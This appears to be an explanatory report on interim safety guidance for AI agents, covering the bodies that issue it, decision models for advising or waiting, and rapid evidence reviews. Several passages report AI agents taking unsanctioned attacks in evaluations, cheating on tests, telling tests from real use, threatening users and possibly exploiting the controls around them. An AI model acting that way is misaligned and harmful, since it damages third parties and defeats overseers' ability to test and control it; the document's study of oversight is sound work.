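# Interim Safety Guidance for Fast-Moving AI Deployments

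## What interim guidance is and who issues it for AI

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post with practical advice for organisations that run AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools, often with little human approval of individual steps. The NCSC called the advice interim and was still working on formal guidance, which will eventually replace the post, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

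Interim guidance is non-binding advice that an institution issues before the evidence is settled, with a stated intention to review or replace it. The August post fits each part of that definition. The NCSC describes itself in its slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, as neither a policy department nor a regulator, so organisations don't have to follow its advice, though advice can gain legal weight by other routes. The evidence was also unsettled. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency expects effective practices to change as the technology matures and the evidence develops. The agency also announced in advance that it would replace the guidance.

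Interim guidance differs from other guidance because its issuer commits publicly at the outset to revising it, so readers can plan for the change. An agency can also revise any other advice it has given, even a manual that everyone took to be permanent.

### The same advice as a rule, a warning, a finding and a draft

The August post recommended that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. The NCSC added that ending the AI process may not be enough, and operators may also have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model. The table puts this point in five forms, using illustrative wording rather than quotations.

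| Form | Halting an agent, in that form | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interim guidance | "Make sure you can halt an agent and cut its network access at once. We will replace this advice when formal guidance is ready." | Act on it now, or decline to, and watch for the replacement |
| Binding rule | "An operator must be able to halt an agent within 60 seconds. Failure to comply carries a fine." | Comply or face the penalty |
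| Warning | "Agents that nobody can stop quickly may damage systems far from the one they work in." | Take notice and work out a response |
| Research finding | "In our tests, ending the agent's process did not always end its network traffic." | Judge whether the result carries over to other systems |
| Draft for consultation | "We propose to advise operators to keep a means of halting agents. Should this cover agents that only make suggestions?" | Send comments; there is nothing to act on yet |

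People most easily confuse interim guidance with drafts, because both are provisional. Issuers publish a draft to get criticism before anyone relies on it, but they publish interim guidance for people to rely on immediately. A concept note comes before a draft and describes the document an agency has in mind. For example, *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

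The same offices can issue findings, warnings and advice, which blurs the line between them in practice. On 28 September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on. The finding alone doesn't imply a recommendation. A reader could conclude that firms should isolate the model more strictly, that they should wait for a better one, or that the simulations resemble real work too little to matter. Turning the finding into advice requires judging the costs and how closely the test resembles actual use. The NCSC's news release *Cyber chief* warned that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within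 two years. It also called for urgent investment in resilience, which is advice of a sort, but much too general to help an engineer choose which control to install.

A document labelled "interim" is not always interim guidance. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which AISI coordinated, appeared in May 2024 as an interim report, but it summarised evidence and disagreements among scientists, so it belongs with findings rather than guidance. The framework for testing frontier models (the most capable ones) that the White House finalised in August 2026 is harder to classify. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework is voluntary, and the White House had not released it by September. It may well be provisional too, but outsiders cannot follow it, criticise it or notice when it changes, so it does little of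 what interim guidance is meant to do.

### Deep uncertainty, ordinary risk and ignorance

How firm advice can be depends on the kind of uncertainty the issuer faces. Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model (what leads to what) or the value of the outcomes. Ordinary risk is easier to plan for. Suppose a firm has put 10,000 similar invoices through an agent, and the agent misread 50. The firm cannot tell which of the next 10,000 the agent will misread, but it can expect about 50 errors and budget for them, as long as the agent and the kind of invoice stay the same.

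Simple ignorance is different because the missing fact can be found by a known procedure. Before July 2026, an outsider might not have known how the Chinese model Kimi K3 compared with American models in cyber capability. AISI and its US counterpart tested it and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

All three parts of the definition apply to the question of how often agents with wide permissions, working in ordinary firms, will do serious damage that nobody asked for.

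Known incidents include one at AISI itself, where staff found that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But the probability of such incidents is unknown, because a list of them doesn't include the number of uneventful runs or the number of incidents that went unnoticed.

The causal model is also unsettled. In October AISI published an investigation of why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned attack, but the tests that might reveal the causes are hard to interpret. The institute's researchers have reported that raising the limit on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability, and that they found cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations. Organisations will also value the outcomes differently, since one may gladly accept a small chance of a breach in return for a large saving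 in labour, while another would refuse.

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, wrote in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), "We do not yet know the full extent of these risks."

When equally informed experts give very different numbers, one expert's confidence does not turn deep uncertainty into ordinary risk. Advisers can also be deeply uncertain about one question and still know plenty about others. For example, nobody can say how often an agent will misuse a password, but an agent that never had access to the password cannot misuse it. Advice under deep uncertainty is possible largely because facts like this one hold whatever the probabilities are.

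### The bodies that give the advice

An AI safety body is a public institution that evaluates AI systems or advises on their safety or security. This definition excludes AI companies' own safety teams and private evaluators. Most AI safety bodies are testing institutes, standards agencies or national cyber agencies, and several have changed their names.

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. Kyle said "security" better described what its staff had always worked on, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than bias or freedom of speech. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release and informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments.

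It has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the same gap in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. They listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop.

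The US counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name reflects a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems as before. It does not mean superintelligence in the usual sense of a mind beyond human ability.

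NIST's mandate page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, commits the centre to developing guidelines and best practices with the rest of NIST, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That is an unusual duty for a body that also assesses the technology's dangers, though the two roles need not conflict in any given case.

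*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. As of 8 November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings could now be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. While the reports stay private, outsiders cannot check the evidence behind any advice the centre gives.

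NIST, the centre's parent, is a standards agency that writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. National cyber agencies, including the NCSC, approach AI from their work protecting networks and tend to write for the people who run those networks. In May 2026, six such agencies, two from the US and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

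There is also an international network of institutes, whose ten members include Kenya and the European Union. It used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names, while Australia, Canada and Singapore still have AI safety institutes.

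These bodies address quite different readers:

- **Developers of frontier models.** In the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI offered to work with them on technical practices and disclaimed any wish to mandate requirements.
- **Organisations that deploy AI.** The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) marks its web page on the May guidance as written for government and for large organisations and infrastructure. The NCSC's August advice was mainly for organisations that build environments in which agents have significant autonomy.
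- **Independent evaluators.** The international network completed its first best practice document in July 2026, and wrote it for third parties who test AI systems, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records.
- **The public.** The NCSC counts wider society among those it advises. Somebody who installs an agent on a home computer would still have trouble using the August post, with its service-aware proxies and immutable logs.

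None of the bodies described here relies on orders to get its AI advice followed. They have expertise, some privileged access to models and the standing of a government office, and their advice works to the extent that readers believe it. If they lose that trust, they have very little influence left, unlike a regulator, which can enforce even a clumsy rule.

### Why AI deployment strains the usual process

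The Associated Press report contrasts AI with cars. US government researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the results, publish them and prescribe national standards. This process is slow, but it works well enough because next year's cars are much like the ones tested.

AI systems, by contrast, change quickly. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of tasks frontier models could complete alone in its narrow set of cyber tests had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. If, for illustration, a doubling takes six months and a formal standard takes three years from proposal to publication, task length would double six times in that period, making the tasks 64 times as long. With a doubling time of four months, they would be 512 times as long. An agency might need six weeks to publish a short advisory post, and in that time task length would grow by less than a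 fifth at the slower rate. Such a trend can't be trusted three years ahead, especially when it comes from a narrow set of tests, but even if these numbers are well off, AI systems would still change much faster than formal standards.

On 12 October 2026, AISI wrote that progress in recent months had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. It hoped that best practice could "later inform formal technical standards", so the standards would come last. Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks.

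Some advice ages more slowly than that, so a single document can contain recommendations that will last for years alongside others that will be wrong by spring. The recommendation to keep a means of halting an agent applies whether the agent can work alone for an hour or a week. Advice to trust one particular barrier may not last, because a more capable agent may find a way through it. The NCSC warned in August that agents might discover and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them.

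The other strain is that organisations were already running agents, and several incidents had already happened, when the NCSC wrote its post. An agency in that position cannot hold the product back until the tests are done, so it can only issue provisional guidance or leave people to manage with what they have.

An issuer of interim guidance has four questions to answer. The first is how much harm, or how much evidence, justifies issuing advice that may turn out to be wrong. The second is which steps of a proper evidence review an agency can skip when it has weeks instead of years. The third is how to label the advice so readers know how sure the issuer is and how long the advice will stand. The fourth is how to revise it, including who watches for new evidence, what obliges the issuer to reconsider, and how people learn that the old advice no longer holds.

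## Deciding when to issue advice

An agency that suspects a hazard can err by issuing advice that proves wrong or needless, or by keeping quiet about a hazard that turns out to be real. More evidence would make both mistakes less likely, but collecting it takes time, during which people keep using the systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

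The previous year's edition described the first mistake more mildly, saying that early measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary" (quoted in Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). An agency can withdraw a measure that merely fails, but an entrenched one is much harder to remove. Interim guidance is an attempt to act early without entrenching anything.

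### The argument for advising early

One reason to issue advice early is that badly configured agents can keep doing damage while an agency waits. Delay can also make the problem harder to fix. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet as an example. Its designers wrote protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were writing about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses persisted and were locked in by the time the internet became a commercial network.

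This premise holds only if the hazard is real and the advice would have reduced it. The internet example can't establish either point for AI agents, because it was chosen by people who already knew the outcome, and false alarms rarely become case studies. Bommasani and colleagues themselves caution that no two cases of technological change are entirely parallel.

Early advice is also easier to justify when the measures it recommends are cheap and easy for the reader to undo. A firm can log what its agents do, or keep a means of halting them, and drop either measure later. The agency has to judge cost and reversibility from the reader's position rather than its own. It can easily withdraw its advice, but a firm that has already rebuilt its network because of that advice can't get its money back.

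The remaining premise, that silence is also a choice, is true, but an agency rarely has to choose between advice and silence. It can publish a test result or a warning and let readers decide how to respond, which commits it to much less. If it says nothing about agents, a firm may conclude that officials see no problem, or it may take its advice from the company that sells the agent. If the hazard proves real, people will ask what the agency knew and when. But readers infer little from silence when they never expected a statement, since no cyber agency comments on every new product.

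People often reduce this argument to the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one excuse for waiting, but it is much less helpful when the measure itself might do serious damage. For example, an instruction to switch off every agent might do such damage in a hospital that relies on agents to schedule its staff.

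According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the principle for a different reason. They hold that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them, so policymakers shouldn't act on them. This is a serious objection to advice that depends on such an estimate, but advice to keep a means of halting an agent doesn't depend on one.

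### The argument for waiting

Wrong advice leads firms to spend money on useless controls and neglect better ones. If an agency then has to reverse itself, as health agencies did over masks in 2020, fewer people may listen the next time. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues warned in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that significant legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers passed it without clearly understanding the risks. This objection applies less to interim guidance than to legislation, but wrong guidance can still waste money and damage trust, and an agency has to weigh those harms when deciding whether to issue advice.

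Early rules can also favour incumbents. A recommendation that takes one full-time engineer to meet uses a tenth of a ten-person start-up's workforce, but a negligible share of a 5,000-person company's. The California report warns against burdensome requirements that unfairly support established firms. A start-up can ignore advice only until a large customer or an insurer makes compliance a condition of doing business. An agency can reduce the problem by describing a result ("be able to cut the agent's network access immediately") and letting firms find the cheapest way to achieve it.

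An agency may also delay advice because it hopes better evidence is coming. Waiting has what economists call option value, because someone who keeps a choice open can make it later with better information. That value depends on two conditions that people tend to take for granted: somebody must be producing the information, and it must be capable of changing the decision. An agency that would give the same advice whatever the tests found gains nothing by waiting for them.

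The second condition often fails for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Companies also hold much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the choices that led to it, so outside researchers could have waited indefinitely for that evidence. An agency can fairly use the second condition to justify waiting if it can name the study it is waiting for and the month it expects the results.

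### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

These arguments peaked in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published the same month with 17 signatories, gave the most careful statement of this position. It said that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". It also called for researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what existing tools such as search engines already pose.

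The signatories called for more transparency from developers, early-warning systems that combine laboratory tests with reports of real-world harm, and a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific dangerous capability, to candidate policy responses. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about how likely a condition is could still agree on what to do if it arose.

A 2024 commentary in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described the subtext of "evidence-based" as a wish to leave catastrophic risks unaddressed until somebody had proved them. Casper and colleagues developed that suspicion into an argument. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but they object to citing a lack of evidence as a reason to postpone rules that would produce it.

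Part of Casper and colleagues' case is that the existing evidence is skewed. Researchers study what is easy to measure, companies disclose selectively, and a long run without accidents reassures people more than it should. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986. They also describe how industries used a "deny and delay" strategy in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, repeatedly asking for more research before anyone acted. They add that five of the 17 signatories had undisclosed ties to businesses that AI regulation might affect. The signatories' statement later gained a note that several had unlisted affiliations. Readers are entitled to know about such ties, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

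The tobacco comparison supports only the narrow conclusion that companies with money at stake shouldn't decide how much evidence is enough. According to the California report, robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but American cigarette packets carried no compulsory warning until 1966. Officials in that case failed to act on good evidence, whereas AI safety bodies mostly have to act before good evidence exists.

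More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a required nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures. In response to the complaint that these would burden developers, they say that the largest developers have already promised to do many of them. That is a fair answer for the largest developers, but it doesn't help a small firm that merely uses an agent.

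Interim guidance can use the same distinction. Advice to keep agents away from payment systems is substantive, while advice to log what agents do and report incidents is process advice, which brings better evidence sooner.

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 statement, was also a lead writer of the California report, which nine months later recommended that lawmakers adopt policies that generate evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls on policymakers to set up evidence-generating reporting by frontier developers. On interim guidance, the disagreement is about how far non-binding advice commits firms in practice. The signatories' high standard doesn't apply if firms can easily drop the advice, but it applies almost in full if customers and courts soon treat the advice as binding.

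### A worked example

A small model shows which considerations decide between issuing and waiting. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a cyber agency is considering whether to advise firms to put a separate network barrier around each AI agent. It can issue the advice now or wait for better evidence. Let

- p be the chance that the hazard is real and the measure works;
- H be the monthly harm that the measure would then avert;
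- C be the monthly cost of compliance;
- W be the number of months until better evidence arrives;
- T be the trust that the agency loses if it reverses the advice;
- S be the trust that the agency loses if it stays silent about a real hazard.

H, C, T and S must be in the same unit, such as millions of pounds. Putting a monetary value on trust is artificial, but an agency that refuses to do so still trades trust against harm in every decision.

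Over W months, issuing now brings an expected gain of W(pH − C). It also spares the agency the loss S if the hazard is real, which is worth pS. Against this stands a chance of 1 − p that the agency will have to reverse its advice and lose T. So the agency should issue now if

W(pH − C) + pS > (1 − p)T

If p = 0.3, H = 10, C = 1, W = 3, T = 8 and S = 4, the left side is 3 × (3 − 1) + 1.2 = 7.2 and the right side is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so the agency should issue the advice. If compliance costs 2.5 a month instead of 1, the left side falls to 2.7 and the agency should wait. At that cost, issuing the advice would break even at a p of about 0.37.

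Suppose a label that plainly tells readers the advice is provisional cuts T from 8 to 3. The right side drops to 2.1, and issuing the advice is again the better choice, although the hazard and the barrier are unchanged.

| Case | Left side | Right side | Decision at p = 0.3 | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, T = 8 | 7.2 | 5.6 | Issue | 0.26 |
| C = 2.5, T = 8 | 2.7 | 5.6 | Wait | 0.37 |
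| C = 2.5, T = 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | Issue | 0.28 |

The length of the wait also matters. In the first case, each month adds 2 to the left side, so issuing is better only if the evidence is more than 2.2 months away. In the second case, each month adds 0.5, so the agency should wait for any evidence due within 8.8 months. If C is larger than pH, a longer wait makes issuing worse, because firms pay more each month than they can expect to save.

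The model also assumes that every firm complies. If only half do, the averted harm and the compliance cost both halve, the left side in the first case falls to 4.2, and the agency should wait. (That is if T stays at 8. It would probably fall as well, since the agency would have misled fewer firms.)

A more serious simplification is the assumption that costs stop when the agency withdraws the advice. Suppose that firms must spend an extra 5 at the start on equipment they cannot resell. That money is wasted only if the hazard is not real or the barrier doesn't work, because otherwise they would have had to buy the equipment eventually. This adds 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to the right side of the first case, which rises to 9.1, and the agency should now wait. The 3.5 is the option value of waiting. But harm can also be irreversible. If three months without barriers would leave lasting damage worth 10, the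 left side gains 3 and reaches 10.2, so the agency should issue the advice. Option value is therefore a reason to avoid whichever mistake is harder to undo, which will not always mean waiting.

### When nobody can supply the probability

Everything so far has depended on p = 0.3. Under deep uncertainty one expert may say 0.05 and another 0.7.

An agency in this position can compare regrets instead. Regret is how much worse a choice turned out than the best choice would have. Under the minimax regret rule, the agency picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on the models economists use to study climate policy, recommends methods of this kind for finding strategies that are least sensitive to wrong assumptions. The losses below are for C = 2.5 and T = 8, and they exclude any harm that would occur whatever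 the agency did.

| | Hazard real and measure works | Hazard not real, or measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Issue now | 7.5 (compliance) | 15.5 (compliance 7.5, trust 8) |
| Wait | 34 (harm 30, trust 4) | 0 |
| Regret of the wrong choice | 26.5, for waiting | 15.5, for issuing |

The regret, or extra loss from making the wrong choice, is 26.5 for waiting and 15.5 for issuing advice. An agency that follows minimax regret therefore issues the advice, although waiting has the better expected value at p = 0.3.

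The two methods disagree because minimax regret does not use p. With two options and two possible states of the world, it always picks the option that expected value would pick if p were 0.5. So an agency that rejects 0.3 as unfounded and switches to minimax regret acts as if the chance were 0.5, which seems no better founded. The rule also gives a lot of influence to whoever lists the possibilities, because adding a harm of 1,000 a month to the list can make the agency issue almost any advice.

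An agency that uses the rule therefore needs some test of plausibility for what goes on the list, such as a known mechanism or a laboratory demonstration. It shouldn't require that harm has already happened. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

An even more cautious rule, called max-min, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes its results as often too conservative, and the example shows why if the compliance cost is raised to 8 a month. The worst outcome is then a loss of 32 for issuing and still 34 for waiting, so an agency that follows max-min would issue the advice, and firms would spend 8 a month to guard against a harm of 10 a month that may not exist. Under minimax regret the agency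 would wait, since the largest regret is 32 for issuing and 10 for waiting.

Climate researchers have applied this kind of reasoning to the timing of emission cuts. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across many economic models without giving each model a probability, and argues for faster cuts. That doesn't make early action right for every deeply uncertain problem. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a late start has lasting effects, whereas a firm can often correct a badly configured agent in an afternoon.

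### Robust decisions and adaptive pathways

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a fuller method called robust decision making around 2000. The analyst starts with some candidate policies, whereas most analysts first try to agree on what is likely and then work out the best policy. The analyst runs a computer model of each policy through many possible futures and looks for the conditions in which it fails. The decision-makers then change the policies to remove the worst failures, and the analyst runs the model again.

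*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early use of the method, in which Lempert and a colleague asked whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. The pair ran their model on 1,611 combinations of assumptions and measured the regret of each policy in each one. A tax with a subsidy could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the new technologies got cheaper with scale or people learned something useful by using them. Decision-makers could then debate those conditions, which are narrower and easier to investigate than the whole future of the economy.

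The same exercise for the barrier advice, at C = 2.5 and T = 8, would depend heavily on H. If the barrier averts 5 a month, the break-even p is 0.57; if it averts 20, the break-even p is 0.22. An analyst would then look for advice that is less sensitive to such estimates. If firms could, for 0.2 a month, keep a simple means of halting their agents, and if this averted 5 a month and a clear label held T at 3, the break-even p would be about 0.16. Experts whose estimates of p ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 could all support that advice without resolving their disagreement.

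The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad raise two difficulties. First, the method may bring back the probabilities it is supposed to do without. If an analyst calls the barrier advice robust because issuing it is the better choice for every p from 0.37 to 1, which is 63% of the range, measuring the range that way treats every value of p as equally likely, and that is a probability judgement. Second, they ask why the method should aim for a policy that does well enough in many futures rather than the best policy by some standard that rewards robustness.

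Mogensen and Thorstad think that both difficulties may have answers. For the second, they borrow from approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If each possible future is treated as a voter, a robust policy is the one with the most approvals. The comparison makes the aim easier to defend, but the analyst still decides which futures to include.

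Climate economists have models to run, even if they distrust them, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI agents cause harm across an economy. An AI safety body would have to build one first, which could easily take longer than getting the evidence it was waiting for. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that such methods can repair the broken conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public. That may be true where the parties accept a common model. Without one, an agency can still use a spreadsheet to check, in an afternoon, under which assumptions a piece of advice would fail.

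*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a related method that deals directly with timing. A planner sets a long-term aim, commits only to short-term actions, and establishes a framework to guide later ones. The planner expects each action to stop working under some future conditions and decides beforehand which action would come next. Somebody then watches for signs that those conditions are approaching. Dutch water planners use the approach to avoid relying on a single climate forecast.

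For AI agents, a pathway might begin with advice to log actions and keep a way to halt the agent. If incident reports showed agents getting past ordinary network limits, the agency would advise separate barriers. If a year of logs contained no such cases, it would drop the more tedious logging. AI developers already make similar "if-then" commitments, which the law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes as promises to add protections when a model's capabilities cross a threshold. The blueprint that the 2024 signatories wanted has the same form.

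A pathway works only if the signals it depends on arrive early enough to be useful. If firms need four months to install barriers, and serious harm follows two months after the first warning sign, waiting for that sign means the barriers will be in place two months too late. The agency must also be able to detect the signal. That is doubtful in the UK, because the parliamentary committee identified a lack of mandatory incident reporting there.

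### A practical test

An agency with a week to decide can get most of the benefit of these methods by asking four questions, none of which requires a value for p. How much will the advice cost the people who follow it (C in the model)? Can they undo the changes they make? How fast would harm build up if the hazard were real (H)? How soon will better evidence arrive (W)? The second question corresponds to the money that firms can't recover. The table applies these questions to four invented cases.

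| Possible advice | Cost | Can readers undo it? | Speed of harm | Better evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a means of halting each agent | Low | Yes | Unknown | No date | Issue now |
| Replace passwords that a flaw in an agent has exposed to attackers | Moderate | Mostly | Days | Weeks | Issue today |
| Rebuild the network around one company's barrier | High | No | Unknown | Two months | Wait, and publish the test results so far |
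| Stop using agents to schedule hospital staff | High | Partly | Possibly fast | Six weeks | Split the advice |

The agency should consider cost and reversibility first because it can usually learn about both by phoning a few of the affected firms, whereas nobody may know how quickly harm would occur. If following the advice is cheap and easy to undo, the agency hardly needs to answer the other questions. If following it is expensive and permanent, the agency should issue it only if there is a specific reason to expect fast harm or no prospect of better evidence soon. In the second case, it should still look for a cheaper measure first.

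The hospital case is hard because waiting and acting too soon could both hurt patients. If agents are producing unsafe rotas unnoticed, six weeks is a long time to wait. If they aren't, a sudden return to manual scheduling could needlessly leave wards short of nurses. The agency can advise hospitals today to have a senior nurse check each rota and to keep a manual method ready, then decide whether to advise withdrawal when the evidence comes in.

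## Gathering evidence quickly

Once an agency has decided to issue advice, it has to find out what people already know about the hazard. Health agencies have the most practice at doing this quickly. Normally they rely on systematic reviews, in which researchers follow a prewritten method to look for every relevant study on a question, judge how trustworthy each one is and combine the results. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) cites an average of 67 weeks from registering such a review to publishing it. At that pace, a review registered on the day of the NCSC's August post would be published in about December 2027.

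### The World Health Organization's three speeds

The World Health Organization (WHO) has faster ways to produce guidelines in emergencies. *Meeting public health needs in emergencies* (Norris, 2018) describes three types of guideline, which differ mainly in how long they take to produce.

| | Standard guideline | Rapid advice guideline | Health emergency interim guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 months to 2 years | 2 to 3 months | Several days to 3 or 4 weeks |
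| Questions | Broad or narrow | Few and narrow | Urgent gaps that staff in the field report |
| Evidence | Full systematic reviews | Rapid reviews | Existing reviews, indirect evidence, expert opinion |
| Expert panel | Meets once or twice | Usually meets once, in person or online | Meets online |
| Conflicts of interest | Members declare them | Members declare them | Members declare them |
| WHO's review committee | Must approve the plan and the final text | Must approve both, but works faster | Comments within 24 hours; approval not needed |

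Indirect evidence comes from a similar disease or setting. Norris describes the three types as points on a spectrum. The timings vary a little, and WHO's *Introduction to guidelines* (2023) gives one to three months for rapid advice.

Staff working on a rapid advice guideline save time mainly by asking fewer questions. In its handbook for guideline development, WHO (2014) tells them to keep only focused questions of the highest priority and to drop general background questions. A first look at the literature should take a day or two. The panel still grades the evidence in the usual way, and the rules on conflicts of interest stay the same, but outside experts may not have time to review the draft.

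An emergency interim guideline is usually written without a new systematic review. *Health Emergency Interim Guidelines*, by Ferri and Norris, lists six steps. Staff identify what people in the field need to know, write a short plan, and appoint a panel whose members they have checked for conflicts of interest. They then collect and summarise the evidence and set out the considerations relevant to each decision, and the panel writes the recommendations. WHO produced a guideline on the Zika virus this way in three weeks. Both of the faster types of guideline are labelled "interim" and have a review-by date.

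WHO's 2014 handbook also has a separate type of document called an "interim guideline", which can be confused with the emergency document because of its name. Staff write an interim guideline when a drug or disease is new and they expect more data soon. It takes six to nine months and skips no steps.

An AI safety body needs a rapid guideline for AI agents, and can start work on a standard one at the same time. WHO advises staff to consider carefully whether to issue a rapid advice guideline if an emergency looks likely to last more than six months, since there may be time to develop a standard one. Companies will be running agents for much longer than that, but WHO's test works best when the problem is roughly the same in month eighteen as in month one, and agents change too fast for that.

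An agency could also do all the usual work faster by hiring more people, but Morgan, Florez and colleagues (2018) point out in *Development of rapid guidelines* that this is rarely possible. According to Norris, during the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016 the people who knew most were busy treating patients and running the response, and writing guidelines came second. An AI agency would probably have the same trouble after a serious incident, when the best engineers would be repairing the damage.

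### A rapid review, step by step

A rapid review omits or shortens steps of a full systematic review to finish in weeks or a few months. A review that carries out every step in full is still a systematic review, even if thirty researchers finish it in two months.

The current guidance on rapid reviews comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care. Garritty, Hamel and colleagues (2024), in *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews*, limit a rapid review to six months and make 24 recommendations. They cite only expert opinion for 19 of these, so most of the guidance records what experienced reviewers think works. It was written for reviews of the effects of health interventions, but the same steps apply to questions about AI. Suppose an agency wants to know whether to recommend a separate network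 barrier around each AI agent.

Before starting the review, the team agrees on the exact question with the people who will use it, and writes a protocol. Teams usually save time here by narrowing the scope. Garritty and colleagues suggest limiting a review to a few interventions and at most seven outcomes, which must include both harms and benefits. For the barrier, the team might ask how often agents reach systems they have no permission to use, with and without the barrier, and how many legitimate tasks it blocks. Narrowing the scope is probably the safest way to save time, because it leaves other questions open without making the answer to this one worse.

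A full review searches many databases and looks for unpublished work. A rapid review may search only two databases, include only studies in English, and do a limited search of grey literature, meaning reports published outside academic journals. Reviewers sometimes exclude older studies, but they should justify the cut-off date. A second specialist should check the search terms, since an error in them can make the team miss many studies.

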